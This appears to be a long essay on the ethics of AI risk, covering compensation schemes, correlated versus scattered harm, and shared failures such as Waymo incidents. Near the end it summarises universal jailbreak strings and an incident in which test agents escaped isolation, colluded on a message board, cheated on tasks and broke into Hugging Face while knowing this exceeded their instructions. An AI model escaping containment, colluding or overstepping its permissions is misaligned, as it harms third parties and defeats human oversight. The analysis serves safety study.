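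A chatbot that endangers people with an existing illness resembles the dust case, while a driverless car that might hit anyone crossing the road is more like the wheel case. But an illness rarely makes harm certain, and a developer usually can't find out how far a particular death was determined in advance.

Suikkanen tries to combine the ex ante and ex post views. He counts the harms people suffer at full strength but also lets them complain about the risks they faced. If someone plays Russian roulette on you and the gun doesn't fire, you still have a complaint. In his version of the vaccine case, Ben can complain that the leg vaccine paralysed his leg and that this was certain to happen. Stephen, who dies because the lottery vaccine fails him, can complain about his death and about the 0.1% risk of it he faced. If risk counts for enough, Ben has the stronger complaint and we should choose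 the lottery vaccine.

If risk counts for less, though, we should choose the leg vaccine. Suikkanen sees it as an advantage that his theory can match any plausible verdict if we give risk the right weight. But this doesn't help someone who doesn't already know the right verdict. The theory also seems to count Ben's paralysis twice, once as a harm and again as a certainty of that harm.

### A developer that could identify vulnerable users

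In the earlier split of the running example, 1 million vulnerable users faced a yearly risk of 40 per million. A developer that can't identify them can only tell each user that the average risk is 1 per million, which costs $10. Once it can identify them, it has to justify to each of them a risk that costs $400. If the chatbot is worth $50 a year to a vulnerable user, the benefit seems to outweigh the risk when the developer knows only the average, but not once it knows that the user is vulnerable.

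Frick's condition removes any reason the ex ante view might give a developer not to find out which users are vulnerable, because ignorance is an excuse only if finding out would cost too much. Excluding all the vulnerable users would prevent 40 cases of severe harm, valued at $400 million, but deprive those users of $50 million in benefits, so a perfect test would be worth up to $3.50 for each of the 100 million users. Testing might cost less than that, since AI companies already run classifiers on conversations. But real tests raise many false alarms, so the developer still couldn't justify harsh treatment of everyone flagged.

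Even a careful developer can't give each user a personal risk figure, because its estimates describe groups. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, concludes from this that moral principles shouldn't refer to quantified individual risks at all. That may go too far, but the problem does weaken the justification a developer can offer, because it can tell a user only that the release was best for an average member of the group it put them in.

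Developers also learn more about their users after release. Frick's reply to a different objection applies here. The objection is that the ex ante view seems to permit a rule that picks people at random for painful medical experiments, because the rule could improve everyone's prospects in advance. Frick replies that each later act under the rule must also be justifiable to everyone at the time, and that nobody could justify the experiment to an unwilling subject. Similarly, a developer that keeps offering an unchanged chatbot to a user it knows is in crisis is making a new decision, which it can't defend by pointing to the user's good prospects on the day of release.

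The ex ante view can also favour identified people too much. In another of Frick's cases, we can either rescue one trapped miner or use the money to cut the risk of death for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. The ex ante view requires us to save the trapped miner, because his complaint is by far the strongest. It would require the same if there were a million other miners and 20,000 of them would die as a result. Frick concedes that other moral considerations have to override this requirement at some point. A developer faces a similar choice if it can either pay staff to help one user clearly in danger or spend the money making the model safer for everyone.

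### What consent and warnings add

The calculations above assume that the product is worth the same to every user. If users can choose, someone who values the product at only $5 can decline it when its risk is $10. A good warning helps people make that choice. It can also help them avoid harm later, for example by listing signs that they should stop, such as talking to the chatbot all night instead of sleeping.

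*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) cites Scanlon's view that choosing to face a risk typically affects what others owe you only to the extent that your choice could have made the harm more likely. A sentence buried in the terms of service therefore does very little to justify the risk, because it gives users no real opportunity to avoid harm. Even a good warning may not protect someone who was healthy when they read it and has since lost touch with reality. A user who accepts the risks of a chatbot has also not agreed to risks that the developer could easily have removed.

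Consent can't justify a risk to people who had no choice about bearing it. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who gains nothing from air travel and loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. Like Jeb, ten million people live under flight paths, each with a lifetime risk of one in a million. Nobody asked for their consent, and a warning wouldn't help them unless they could move. The argument from Ann doesn't apply to them either, because air travel makes their prospects slightly worse. An ex ante contractualist can still permit air travel, but only by arguing that this tiny risk is a smaller burden than a passenger's loss of air travel would be.

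If the allegations about ChatGPT and her son are true, Suzanne Adams was in a position like Jeb's. A patient who loses medical care because an insurer relied on faulty software is in a similar position. But pedestrians who never ride in a robotaxi may still benefit from one nearby if it crashes less often than a human driver.

### Compensation

If Jeb can't choose whether to face the risk, it seems fair to at least compensate him if it injures him. Endörfer shows that both ex ante and ex post contractualists have reason to agree. On the ex ante view, Jeb can object to allowing air travel without compensation, because a promise to pay him would improve his prospects. On the ex post view, compensation that fully makes up for his loss removes the complaint that would otherwise rule out air travel altogether.

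The two views differ over who should get the money. Suppose $500,000 would fully repair an injury like Jeb's. Among ten million people with a one-in-a-million risk, ten injuries are expected, so compensating the injured would cost $5 million on average. Giving everyone at risk 50 cents would cost the same, and a risk-neutral person would value the two options equally in advance. If everyone were given a dollar instead, an ex ante contractualist would have to prefer that to compensating the injured. Jeb would then lose his arm and receive only a dollar, which Endörfer calls callous. One objection is that people dislike risk and would rather have insurance. Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger payment would outweigh this preference, and he is probably right for such a small risk.

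Compensation can't justify every risk, however. Endörfer gives the example of someone who aims a loaded revolver at other people's legs, pulls the trigger and pays those he injures. A developer acts similarly if it knows about a fault it could fix but sets money aside for claims instead.

Money also cannot compensate the dead. Endörfer accepts that the ex post view will generally prohibit an activity that is expected to kill people and prevents no comparable harm. The view can permit an activity that prevents more deaths than it causes if the number of people affected may decide between equally strong complaints, which contractualists dispute. An ex post contractualist could therefore approve of a chatbot that prevents 150 deaths and causes 100, but not of one that causes 100 deaths and only saves its users time.

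Many countries have no-fault schemes for vaccine injuries, like the American vaccine fund. Germany started the first in 1961. The reasoning is similar to the argument about Jeb, since the few people injured are harmed by something that partly protects others.

The COVAX compensation scheme for COVID-19 vaccines in 92 low- and middle-income countries shows how this can work. Donors funded it through a levy on each dose, according to Burness Paull's *Vaccine compensation schemes*. A panel of five nurses decided whether the vaccine was the most probable cause of a serious injury. Successful claimants received a lump sum adjusted to their country's cost of living, the Herald reports. COVAX and two other multinational schemes together covered 98 countries. All three paid only for permanent injuries, according to the University of Oxford's *Covid-Vaccine No-Fault Compensation Schemes*.

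These schemes often provide less than the contractualist argument requires. The UK's scheme pays a single sum of £120,000, and only to people left severely disabled. The University of Oxford's *Covid-19 NFCS Policy Briefing* (2026) found that schemes vary hugely in how effectively they deliver compensation, and concluded that they too often fall short. Vaccine makers have their own reasons for supporting them. Their international association, IFPMA (2023), argues that well-designed schemes increase confidence in vaccines and reduce the risk of costly lawsuits. If a scheme for chatbots replaced lawsuits, families would lose a way to obtain the developer's internal documents, unless the scheme required the developer to disclose them.

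**Compensation for harm from AI.** In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, backed by a compensation fund. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself to pay the people injured. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

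Compensating people harmed by chatbots is harder because it is difficult to tell which 100 of the 950 severe cases the system caused. Without evidence that distinguishes them, the chance that the system caused any particular severe case is about 11%, so a panel that paid only when the system was more likely than not to be the cause would reject every claim.

A fund could instead pay every claimant 11% of full compensation, or about $1.05 million each. This would cost no more than paying only the attributable cases in full. But the people the system had harmed would get only about a tenth of what they were owed, and most of the money would go to people it hadn't harmed. That is still better than paying nobody. The fund could also pay more where a user's chat logs gave strong evidence that the chatbot had contributed, for example by encouraging the person's delusions.

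## Why correlated harm is a different problem from scattered harm

A compensation fund for the running example could plan for 100 severe cases a year if they arrived about two a week. The fund would go bankrupt if the system harmed nobody for decades and then 100,000 people in a week, even if the long-run average was still 100 a year. The standard argument for release leaves out this possibility because it assumes that the cases are independent.

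### How correlation affects the total

Let $n$ be the number of users and $p$ each user's risk of severe harm in a year. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the system severely harms user $i$ that year and 0 otherwise. The number of users severely harmed that year is $D = X_1 + \dots + X_n$. Its expected value is $np$ whether or not the harms are correlated, but its variance, the average squared distance from that expected value, depends on the correlations.

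The variance for one user is $p(1-p)$. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair of different users, and there are $n(n-1)$ such pairs. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two users: it is 0 if harm to one says nothing about harm to the other, and 1 if the system always harms both or neither. Each pair's covariance is then $\rho\,p(1-p)$, so

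$$\text{Var}(D) = np(1-p) + n(n-1)\rho\,p(1-p) = np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

With $n = 2$, this is the formula in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) for two people who face the same risk. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far the total tends to be from its average.

The formula multiplies the correlation by the number of users. With 100 million users, a correlation of one in 100 million doubles the variance, but it is too small to detect by comparing users two at a time.

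### Two systems with the same expected harm

Suppose two systems each have 100 million users. The *scattered* system is the one in the running example, with independent harms. The *shared-failure* system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a shared failure, such as a faulty update, that severely harms one user in 1,000, or 100,000 people. In other years it harms nobody. A user's yearly risk is then $\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000}$, or one in a million, the same as in the scattered system.

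| | Scattered system | Shared-failure system |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk per user | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected cases per year | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | about 10 | about 3,160 |
| Chance of a year without any cases | effectively zero | 99.9% |
| Cases in a once-in-a-thousand-years bad year | about 130 | about 100,000 |

The correlation behind this difference is tiny. The chance that the shared-failure system harms two particular users in the same year is $\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000^2}$, or one in a billion. If their risks were independent, it would be one in a trillion. The difference between these two probabilities, divided by $p(1-p)$, gives

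$$\rho = \frac{10^{-9} - 10^{-12}}{10^{-6}(1-10^{-6})} \approx 0.001$$

With 100 million users, even a correlation as small as 0.001 between harms to different users multiplies the variance in the number of people harmed by about 100,000, from 100 to about 10 million.

Adding users doesn't make harm from the shared-failure system more predictable either. With four times as many users, the scattered system would have 400 expected cases and a standard deviation of 20, which is 5% of the average instead of 10%. The shared-failure system's standard deviation would stay at about 32 times its average. If the correlation between users' harms is 0.001, 100 million users average out the risk only about as well as 1,000 independent users.

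The standard deviation is not a complete measure of spread. Bernard and colleagues call one distribution of deaths more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected number of deaths and anyone who dislikes spread, to whatever degree, would find it worse. For two people, a higher correlation always makes the distribution more catastrophic, but with more people this is harder to judge. In one example, three people face either a 60% chance of one death and a 40% chance of three, or a 20% chance of no deaths, a 60% chance of two and a 20% chance of three. These distributions have the same average and standard deviation, but neither is more catastrophic than the other. But of the two systems above, the shared-failure system is more catastrophic even on this strict definition, because its outcomes are nearly always zero and otherwise enormous.

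### Whether people prefer scattered deaths

The US President and Vice President avoid travelling together so that one crash can't kill both, although flying separately nearly doubles the chance that at least one dies. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, contrast this with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four has to fly, and one of the four available planes is defective, but nobody knows which. Schelling thought they should all take the same plane, because each person's chance of survival is the same either way and flying together nearly eliminates the risk of bereavement.

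Economists call it catastrophe aversion when people prefer the option whose possible death tolls vary less, given equal expected deaths. Rheinberger and Treich found more evidence against the common assumption that the public has this preference than for it. They list 19 results from surveys about risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, respondents mostly preferred the more catastrophic option, in three they mostly preferred the less catastrophic one, and three were mixed. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse.

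These surveys are weak evidence about what a developer should do, partly because the answers depend on the wording. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants chose between two responses to a disease threatening 600 people. When the options were worded in terms of lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same options were worded in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble. People may also be unable to feel the difference between 1,000 deaths and 10,000 (psychophysical numbing). Someone who can't feel that difference would accept a catastrophe in a survey without having thought about whether it was acceptable.

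### Sharing risk equally

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that catastrophe aversion conflicts with the aim of sharing risk equally. Suppose 100 people face a danger in which either one particular person is certain to die or everyone has an independent 1% risk of death. Both options have one expected death. The equal risks seem fairer, but they create a 26% chance that two or more people will die.

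This happens whenever the risks are independent. If person $i$ has risk $p_i$, the variance of the total is

$$\sum p_i(1-p_i) = \sum p_i - \sum p_i^2$$

Making the risks more equal leaves $\sum p_i$ unchanged but reduces $\sum p_i^2$, so it increases the variance of the number of deaths. Keeney concluded that anyone whose preferences about the number of deaths favour equal risks must be "risk prone", meaning they prefer a gamble on the number of deaths to the average number for certain.

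Hammerton and colleagues put a choice of this kind to the public in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982). Rheinberger and Treich report that 100 of the 118 respondents would rather sacrifice one anonymous person in a group of 100 than expose everyone in the group to a 1% risk. A later study by Keller and Sarin found the opposite, with 42 of 53 people preferring to share the risk. The anonymous sacrifice also doesn't cleanly test whether people favor equity or avoiding catastrophe, because a lottery to pick the victim would achieve both. Everyone would have the same 1% risk in advance, and exactly one person would die. The lottery makes the risks negatively correlated, since picking one person rules out picking anyone else. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), Keeney and Winkler distinguished equity in people's chances in advance from equity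 in who actually dies.

Keeney's conflict hardly matters for an AI system with small, independent risks. In the earlier split between vulnerable users and everyone else, giving all users the same risk of 1 per million would raise the variance, which starts at about 100, by about 0.0015. A shared failure can add nearly 10 million to it.

When risks can be correlated, equity and catastrophe avoidance are sometimes compatible. Bernard and colleagues start with two people who face independent risks of death of 50% and 25%. A policy that changes both risks to 37.5% is fairer. It is also less catastrophic if it ensures that the two never die together, but much more catastrophic if they always die together. Bernard and colleagues suggest that a better navigation system for cars could have the second effect, because it would reduce the difference between good and bad drivers but a software bug could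 affect all the cars on the same day.

A chatbot developer that gives everyone the same model is in a similar position. It could keep the risks equal but make them less correlated by assigning users at random to ten models with independent faults. If each model had a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of harming one in 1,000 of its own users, the expected number of cases would still be 100, but the standard deviation would fall from 3,160 to about 1,000. The chance of at least one failure in a given year would rise from 0.1% to about 1%, and each failure would harm about 10,000 people instead of 100,000.

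### Counting only expected deaths

If all the cases are deaths, the simplest view is that the two systems are equally bad because they kill the same number of people on average. Each of the 100,000 people who die in a shared failure loses as much as someone who dies alone. Standard cost-benefit analysis leads to the same conclusion, since it multiplies the expected number of deaths by the value of preventing one.

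Giving extra weight to large accidents can lead to many more deaths. Suppose a regulator scores an accident that kills $d$ people as $d^{1.2}$. An accident that kills 100,000 then counts as much as a million separate deaths. The shared-failure system scores $0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000$ a year, while the scattered system scores 100. The regulator should therefore accept up to 1,000 scattered deaths a year to avoid a shared-failure system that would kill 100 a year on average, even though about 900 more people would die each year at that limit.

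The regulator also has to decide which deaths count as one accident. If a new version of a chatbot deepens people's delusions, and 100 users in 40 countries die over the following year, the deaths have a common cause but happened in different places and at different times. The regulator could avoid the question by applying the formula to everyone who dies in the world in a year, which is about 60 million people. But another 100,000 deaths would barely change that total, so each would count almost the same as any other death.

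Some welfare economists reject the simple view for a different reason. Marc Fleurbaey proposed scoring each possible outcome by the level of well-being that would be equally good if everyone had it, then averaging the scores. Suppose life scores 1 and death scores 0, and we dislike inequality enough to think that one survivor and one death are only as good as both people having 0.25. A coin toss that kills both people or neither then scores 0.5, while one that decides which of them dies scores 0.25. Fleurbaey's method therefore favours the first gamble, because both people always end up equally well off.

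This makes little difference to how the two AI systems compare. A shared failure still leaves 999 in 1,000 users unharmed, so the outcome is very unequal. With the same aversion to inequality as in the coin example, Fleurbaey's method rates the shared-failure system as better by about 0.05% of the expected harm. The method makes a large difference only when nearly everyone dies, and in that case its result is hard to accept. It rates a small chance that everyone on Earth dies as better than the same expected number of scattered deaths.

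Bommier and Zuber devised another method, which can represent either an aversion to catastrophes or a preference for them, depending on the sign of one parameter. It doesn't help someone who hasn't already decided which attitude to take. Rheinberger and Treich also point out that any method that gives weight to whether deaths happen together can reject a policy that improves everyone's prospects.

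### The real extra costs of a disaster

A disaster can make each case worse or cause losses that a count of cases doesn't include, so much of the fear of disasters has a better basis than a dislike of large numbers.

**Overwhelmed services.** Suppose the severe cases are injuries, and 10% of the injured die with ordinary hospital care. The scattered system then kills 10 people a year. If 100,000 injured people need a hospital in the same week, the death rate might double to 20%, and the shared-failure system would kill 20 a year on average. These extra deaths are a good reason to prefer the scattered system, but a correct count of expected deaths already includes them.

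Losing both the President and the Vice President would do more than twice as much harm as losing one of them. Losing all of a hospital's surgeons, a power grid's operators or a child's parents can also be worse than the sum of the individual losses. A failure that harms one in 1,000 users at random will rarely remove a whole group like these, but a failure in a system that one hospital or government relies on could do so much more easily.

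**Irreversibility.** The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die with the certainty that 200 people die. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he would give priority to the first. Losing 200 million people would mean losing about two thirds of the American population, and the country might never recover. An event that killed everyone would also prevent all future lives. 100,000 deaths among 100 million users would be terrible, but neither consideration would apply.

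**Unpaid compensation.** At $10 million per case, the scattered system costs about $1 billion a year in compensation. A shared failure would cost $1 trillion at once. Few developers could pay that, so most victims would get very little. If the justification for exposing bystanders to a risk depends on compensating the injured, as Endörfer's example of the farmer suggested, it would not hold for a shared failure, which injures the most people.

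Scattered harm is worse in some ways. Dying together can spare people grief, as in Schelling's example of the family. Victims are also easier to identify when they are harmed by a shared failure. At the earlier baseline of 1,000 cases a year, about 20 people a week would suffer the harm anyway, so if 100,000 cases occurred in one week, nearly all would be attributable to the system.

### Prospects that look the same to every user

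Each user faces a one-in-a-million risk under either system, so anyone who judges a release by each person's prospects has to treat the two systems as equally good. Rheinberger and Treich show that this is true of ex ante approaches in general. Ex post contractualism doesn't clearly count against the shared-failure system either, since there is a 99.9% chance that nobody will have a complaint under it in a given year.

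Judging by prospects takes account of overcrowded hospitals and orphaned children, as it should, because these costs affect people's prospects. A user harmed in a shared failure is less likely to survive than one harmed alone, and a user who escapes it may still lose a parent or find the local hospital full. Judging by prospects leaves out only whether it is bad in itself for many people to suffer at the same time.

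Leaving that out seems right. Suppose the shared-failure system is $1 a year cheaper, and every user still has better prospects with it after allowing for all the extra costs. A developer that chose the scattered system would worsen everyone's prospects to avoid a large number of harms at once, and it is hard to see who would benefit.

However, the argument assumes that the developer knows the risk. The scattered system keeps producing cases, which provide at least some evidence about the rate, but the shared-failure system's figure of 1 in 1,000 has to come almost entirely from an argument about how the system could fail. If the true chance were 1 in 100, every user's risk would be ten times higher than the developer had told them, and the first ten years would most likely still pass without a case. So it is reasonable to be more cautious about shared failures, even for someone who doesn't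 think harm is worse because it strikes many people at once.

### The moral proxy problem

A user and a designer may reasonably want an AI system to take different risks. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom such a system should act for. She distinguishes people who face one choice at a time, such as individual users, from people who can control many copies of the system at once, such as designers and regulators.

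In one of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian stumbling at the roadside while another car comes up from behind in the next lane. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills the two people in the other car. Expected deaths are 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing lanes. Thoma thinks many people would nevertheless stay in the lane to rule out killing two people, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral.

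She then imagines a designer who has to settle 100,000 such cases at once. Always staying in the lane would kill about 300 people. Always changing lanes would kill about 200, with only a 0.7% chance of more than 250. To the designer, staying seems unreasonably cautious. The designer therefore has a strong reason to be risk-neutral, which means choosing the option with the fewest expected deaths.

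If the cars follow their users' cautious preferences, more people will almost certainly die, but if they follow the designer's, a company or a government will impose choices on people who could reasonably have chosen differently. Thoma mentions letting users set their own car's attitude to risk as one way to respect their disagreement, though this would mean accepting the extra deaths.

Thoma says that her 100,000 cases are independent. Suppose instead that the risk of changing lanes comes from a possible flaw in how the software judges the speed of other cars. There is a 1% chance that the flaw exists, and if it does, one lane change in ten kills two people. Each lane change still has a 0.1% chance of a fatal crash, so a user has no reason to judge the risk differently. But a designer who makes the cars always change lanes now has a 99% chance of killing nobody and a 1% chance of killing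 about 20,000 people, unless someone notices the flaw and stops the cars first.

Changing lanes is still very likely to turn out better, with 200 expected deaths against 300 from staying. But her argument is compelling largely because bad luck is mild when the risks are independent. The designer might see 250 deaths instead of 200, still fewer than from staying. When the cars share a flaw, bad luck means 20,000 deaths. Repeating the choice doesn't average out that risk, so a designer who dislikes such gambles faces much the same dilemma as the driver, on a far larger scale.

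Thoma's argument for risk neutrality therefore fails when harms are strongly correlated. Its conclusion may still be right, since a designer could instead justify risk neutrality by the fact that every death counts equally. But that reason also applies to a single driver, so it doesn't explain why drivers and designers should treat risk differently.

The two systems described earlier reverse the usual difference between users and designers. A user has little reason to prefer either system, since their own risk is the same in both. The designer has good reason to be more cautious about the shared-failure system, because only the designer controls the common cause and would have to deal with 100,000 victims at once. Letting users choose their own risk settings wouldn't help if every setting ran on the same faulty software.

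### Limits for hazardous plants

Regulators of chemical plants and similar hazards have long treated the risk to each person and the risk of a large accident separately. An individual-risk limit caps the yearly chance that a plant kills any one person nearby. This cap is the same however many people are nearby, so a plant beside a football stadium can meet it as easily as one beside a farmhouse. A societal-risk limit takes the number of people into account by capping how often accidents of a given size may happen.

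Regulators usually draw the societal limit on a graph called an FN diagram. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, $N$, and the vertical axis gives the yearly frequency, $F$, of accidents that kill at least that many people. Both axes are logarithmic, and the plant's curve must stay below a straight line. If the line has a slope of −1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. A steeper line expresses catastrophe aversion by requiring those accidents to be rarer still.

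In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people was intolerable if it could happen more than once in 5,000 years. Analysts often extend this figure into a line with a slope of −1, meaning that accidents killing ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The Netherlands for many years used a guideline with a slope of −2, which requires them to be a hundred times rarer. Under that guideline, accidents killing ten or more people should happen at most once in 100,000 years, and those killing 100 or more at most once in 10 million years. The limit on individual risk was 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public in the British proposal and 1 in a million per year in the Netherlands.

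Both AI systems would just meet the Dutch individual limit and easily meet the British one. The societal limits give a different result if we treat all the cases as deaths and extend both lines far beyond their intended range:

| Line | Scattered system | Shared-failure system |
|---|---|---|
| Slope −1, through the British figure | 10,000 times too frequent | 10,000 times too frequent |
| Slope −2, the Dutch guideline | 100,000 times too frequent | 10 billion times too frequent |

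The size of these breaches means little, because regulators wrote the limits for a single site, and a product with 100 million users is more like thousands of sites. The comparison between the columns is more useful. With a slope of −1, the two systems rate the same, but with a slope of −2, the shared-failure system rates 100,000 times worse. Regulators rarely give an ethical argument for the slope they choose, and Rheinberger and Treich complain that criteria of this kind lack a good theoretical foundation.

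Another weakness of FN lines is that the result depends only on the point where the plant's curve comes closest to the line or goes furthest above it. A developer that halved the frequency of every smaller failure would get no credit if its largest possible failure stayed the same. Regulators partly correct for this by using the limits only to reject the worst options and then applying a cost-benefit calculation to the rest.

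A societal limit would make an AI developer estimate how often its system could harm many people at once, which a limit on average risk per user doesn't require. Getting a believable estimate would be much harder than setting the limit.

### Why insurers exclude shared AI failures

Insurers rely on losses averaging out across many policies, so correlated harm threatens them directly. An insurer of the scattered system would expect to pay $1 billion a year, with a standard deviation of about $100 million, so it could charge slightly more than the average cost and rarely lose much money. An insurer of the shared-failure system would have the same expected cost but would one day owe $1 trillion, probably more than the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

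Ordinary capital rules might not reveal the problem. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. The shared-failure system causes losses in only one year in 1,000, so a company that insured only this system could meet that requirement without holding any capital against those losses.

An insurer can protect itself by excluding shared failures or capping what it pays for them. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chubb had agreed to cover some AI risks but not "widespread" incidents, such as a fault in one model that affects many clients at once. QBE was limiting its cover for fines under the EU's AI Act to 2.5% of a policy's total limit. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could pay $400 million or $500 million for one company's AI mistake, but couldn't afford thousands of losses from a single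 error at an AI provider.

According to the same report, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities more generally, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, produced optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026. Correlation can't be the only reason for such broad exclusions, because they also remove cover for isolated mistakes. Insurers also have little data on how often AI systems cause losses, and courts haven't settled who is liable for those losses.

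A cap on payouts protects the insurer at the victims' expense. If an insurer limited its total payment for one failure to $10 billion, and the failure harmed 100,000 people who each lost $10 million, each would get $100,000, or 1% of their loss. Someone with the same loss from a system whose harms were scattered could be paid in full.

Governments have sometimes stepped in where private insurers would not cover the largest losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. The insurance and the pool now provide about $16 billion, and the law limits operators' liability to roughly that amount. Congress decides what happens if the damage is greater. A similar scheme for AI could guarantee victims some compensation, but the public would pay for the worst failures of products that developers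 chose to release. Developers would then have less reason to prevent those failures, unless the scheme charged them more when their users depended on the same model.

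## How AI systems come to fail together

Insurers that exclude shared AI failures assume that many AI systems can go wrong at once. This can happen when millions of people use copies of one model, or because of something outside the model, such as a power cut. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

### One flaw in every copy

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a flaw in one copy is in all of them. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was towing backwards at an odd angle. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo concluded that its software had wrongly predicted how a vehicle towed this way would move. A second human driver might well have avoided the pickup, but the second Waymo had the same software and faced almost the same situation.

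Even when all copies of a system have identical weights, users usually run into a flaw at different times, so the cases can stay as scattered as the hundred in the running example. A sudden disaster also needs something that triggers the flaw in many copies at the same time. A mistake by the developer about the rate, however, applies to every copy. If the true risk is five per million instead of one, it is five per million for every user.

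An update can make AI systems fail together by introducing the same flaw everywhere on the same day. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running its software, crashing about 8.5 million Windows machines, including many in hospitals and airlines. This wasn't an AI failure, but AI developers distribute changes in much the same way, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

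An attacker can also exploit many copies of a system at once, because a trick that works on one will usually work on the rest. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used an automated search to find strings of characters that made freely available models answer harmful requests. The strings also worked on commercial models that were not used in the search. They succeeded on about two thirds of requests to Google's PaLM 2, but on only 2% of requests to Anthropic's Claude 2. Someone who finds such a string can also publish it for others to use.

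### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at or near dark junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day. The stalled cars seem to have caused delays but no injuries, although a car stopped in a junction could block an ambulance.

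Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut led to so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited for an answer.

Some invented figures show how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours of driving, and each request takes a minute to answer. Five staff can answer 300 requests an hour and receive only about 100. Now suppose a power cut makes each car ask after every ten minutes of driving. The staff can still answer only 300 requests an hour, which keeps about 50 cars moving. The other 950 stand still and wait more than three hours for an answer.

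Human review therefore itself caused cars to fail together, because it worked only when they needed help at different times. A chatbot developer whose staff review threats to life could have the same problem after a terrorist attack or an earthquake.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It announced a software update that would give every car information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its work with the city's emergency services. These changes address the cause Waymo identified, but ordinary driving can't show whether they would work in another large power cut. A car that requests help less often will also sometimes cross when a person would have told it to wait.

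### The attack on Hugging Face

The Waymo cars stalled because they all encountered the same event. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, can also lead one another into harmful behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but according to its technical report, they began communicating through a shared internal service and found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They accessed limited internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

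OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But of the 533 agents that were on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined.

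These agents had a lot in common before they exchanged any messages. About 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. Many had also received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which led them to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. In rare cases agents had also learned to communicate through improvised channels, and training had then reinforced the habit. Agents had been leaving one another notes in the same service since May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such warning signs.

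All this could have made hundreds of agents cheat separately, but the message board let them build on one another's discoveries. One agent posted login details it had found online, and later discovered a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. When another agent confirmed the discovery, hundreds switched from other projects to the attack. One coordinating agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some of its recruits passed work on to others. Agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions, but they joined because it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

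Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. If so, multiplying one agent's chance of causing harm by the number of agents would have underestimated the danger, even if the estimate for each agent was accurate.

The investigation has important limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their account, though they say the account notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making errors and couldn't rule out deliberate deception. Their remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the explanation comes from OpenAI alone.

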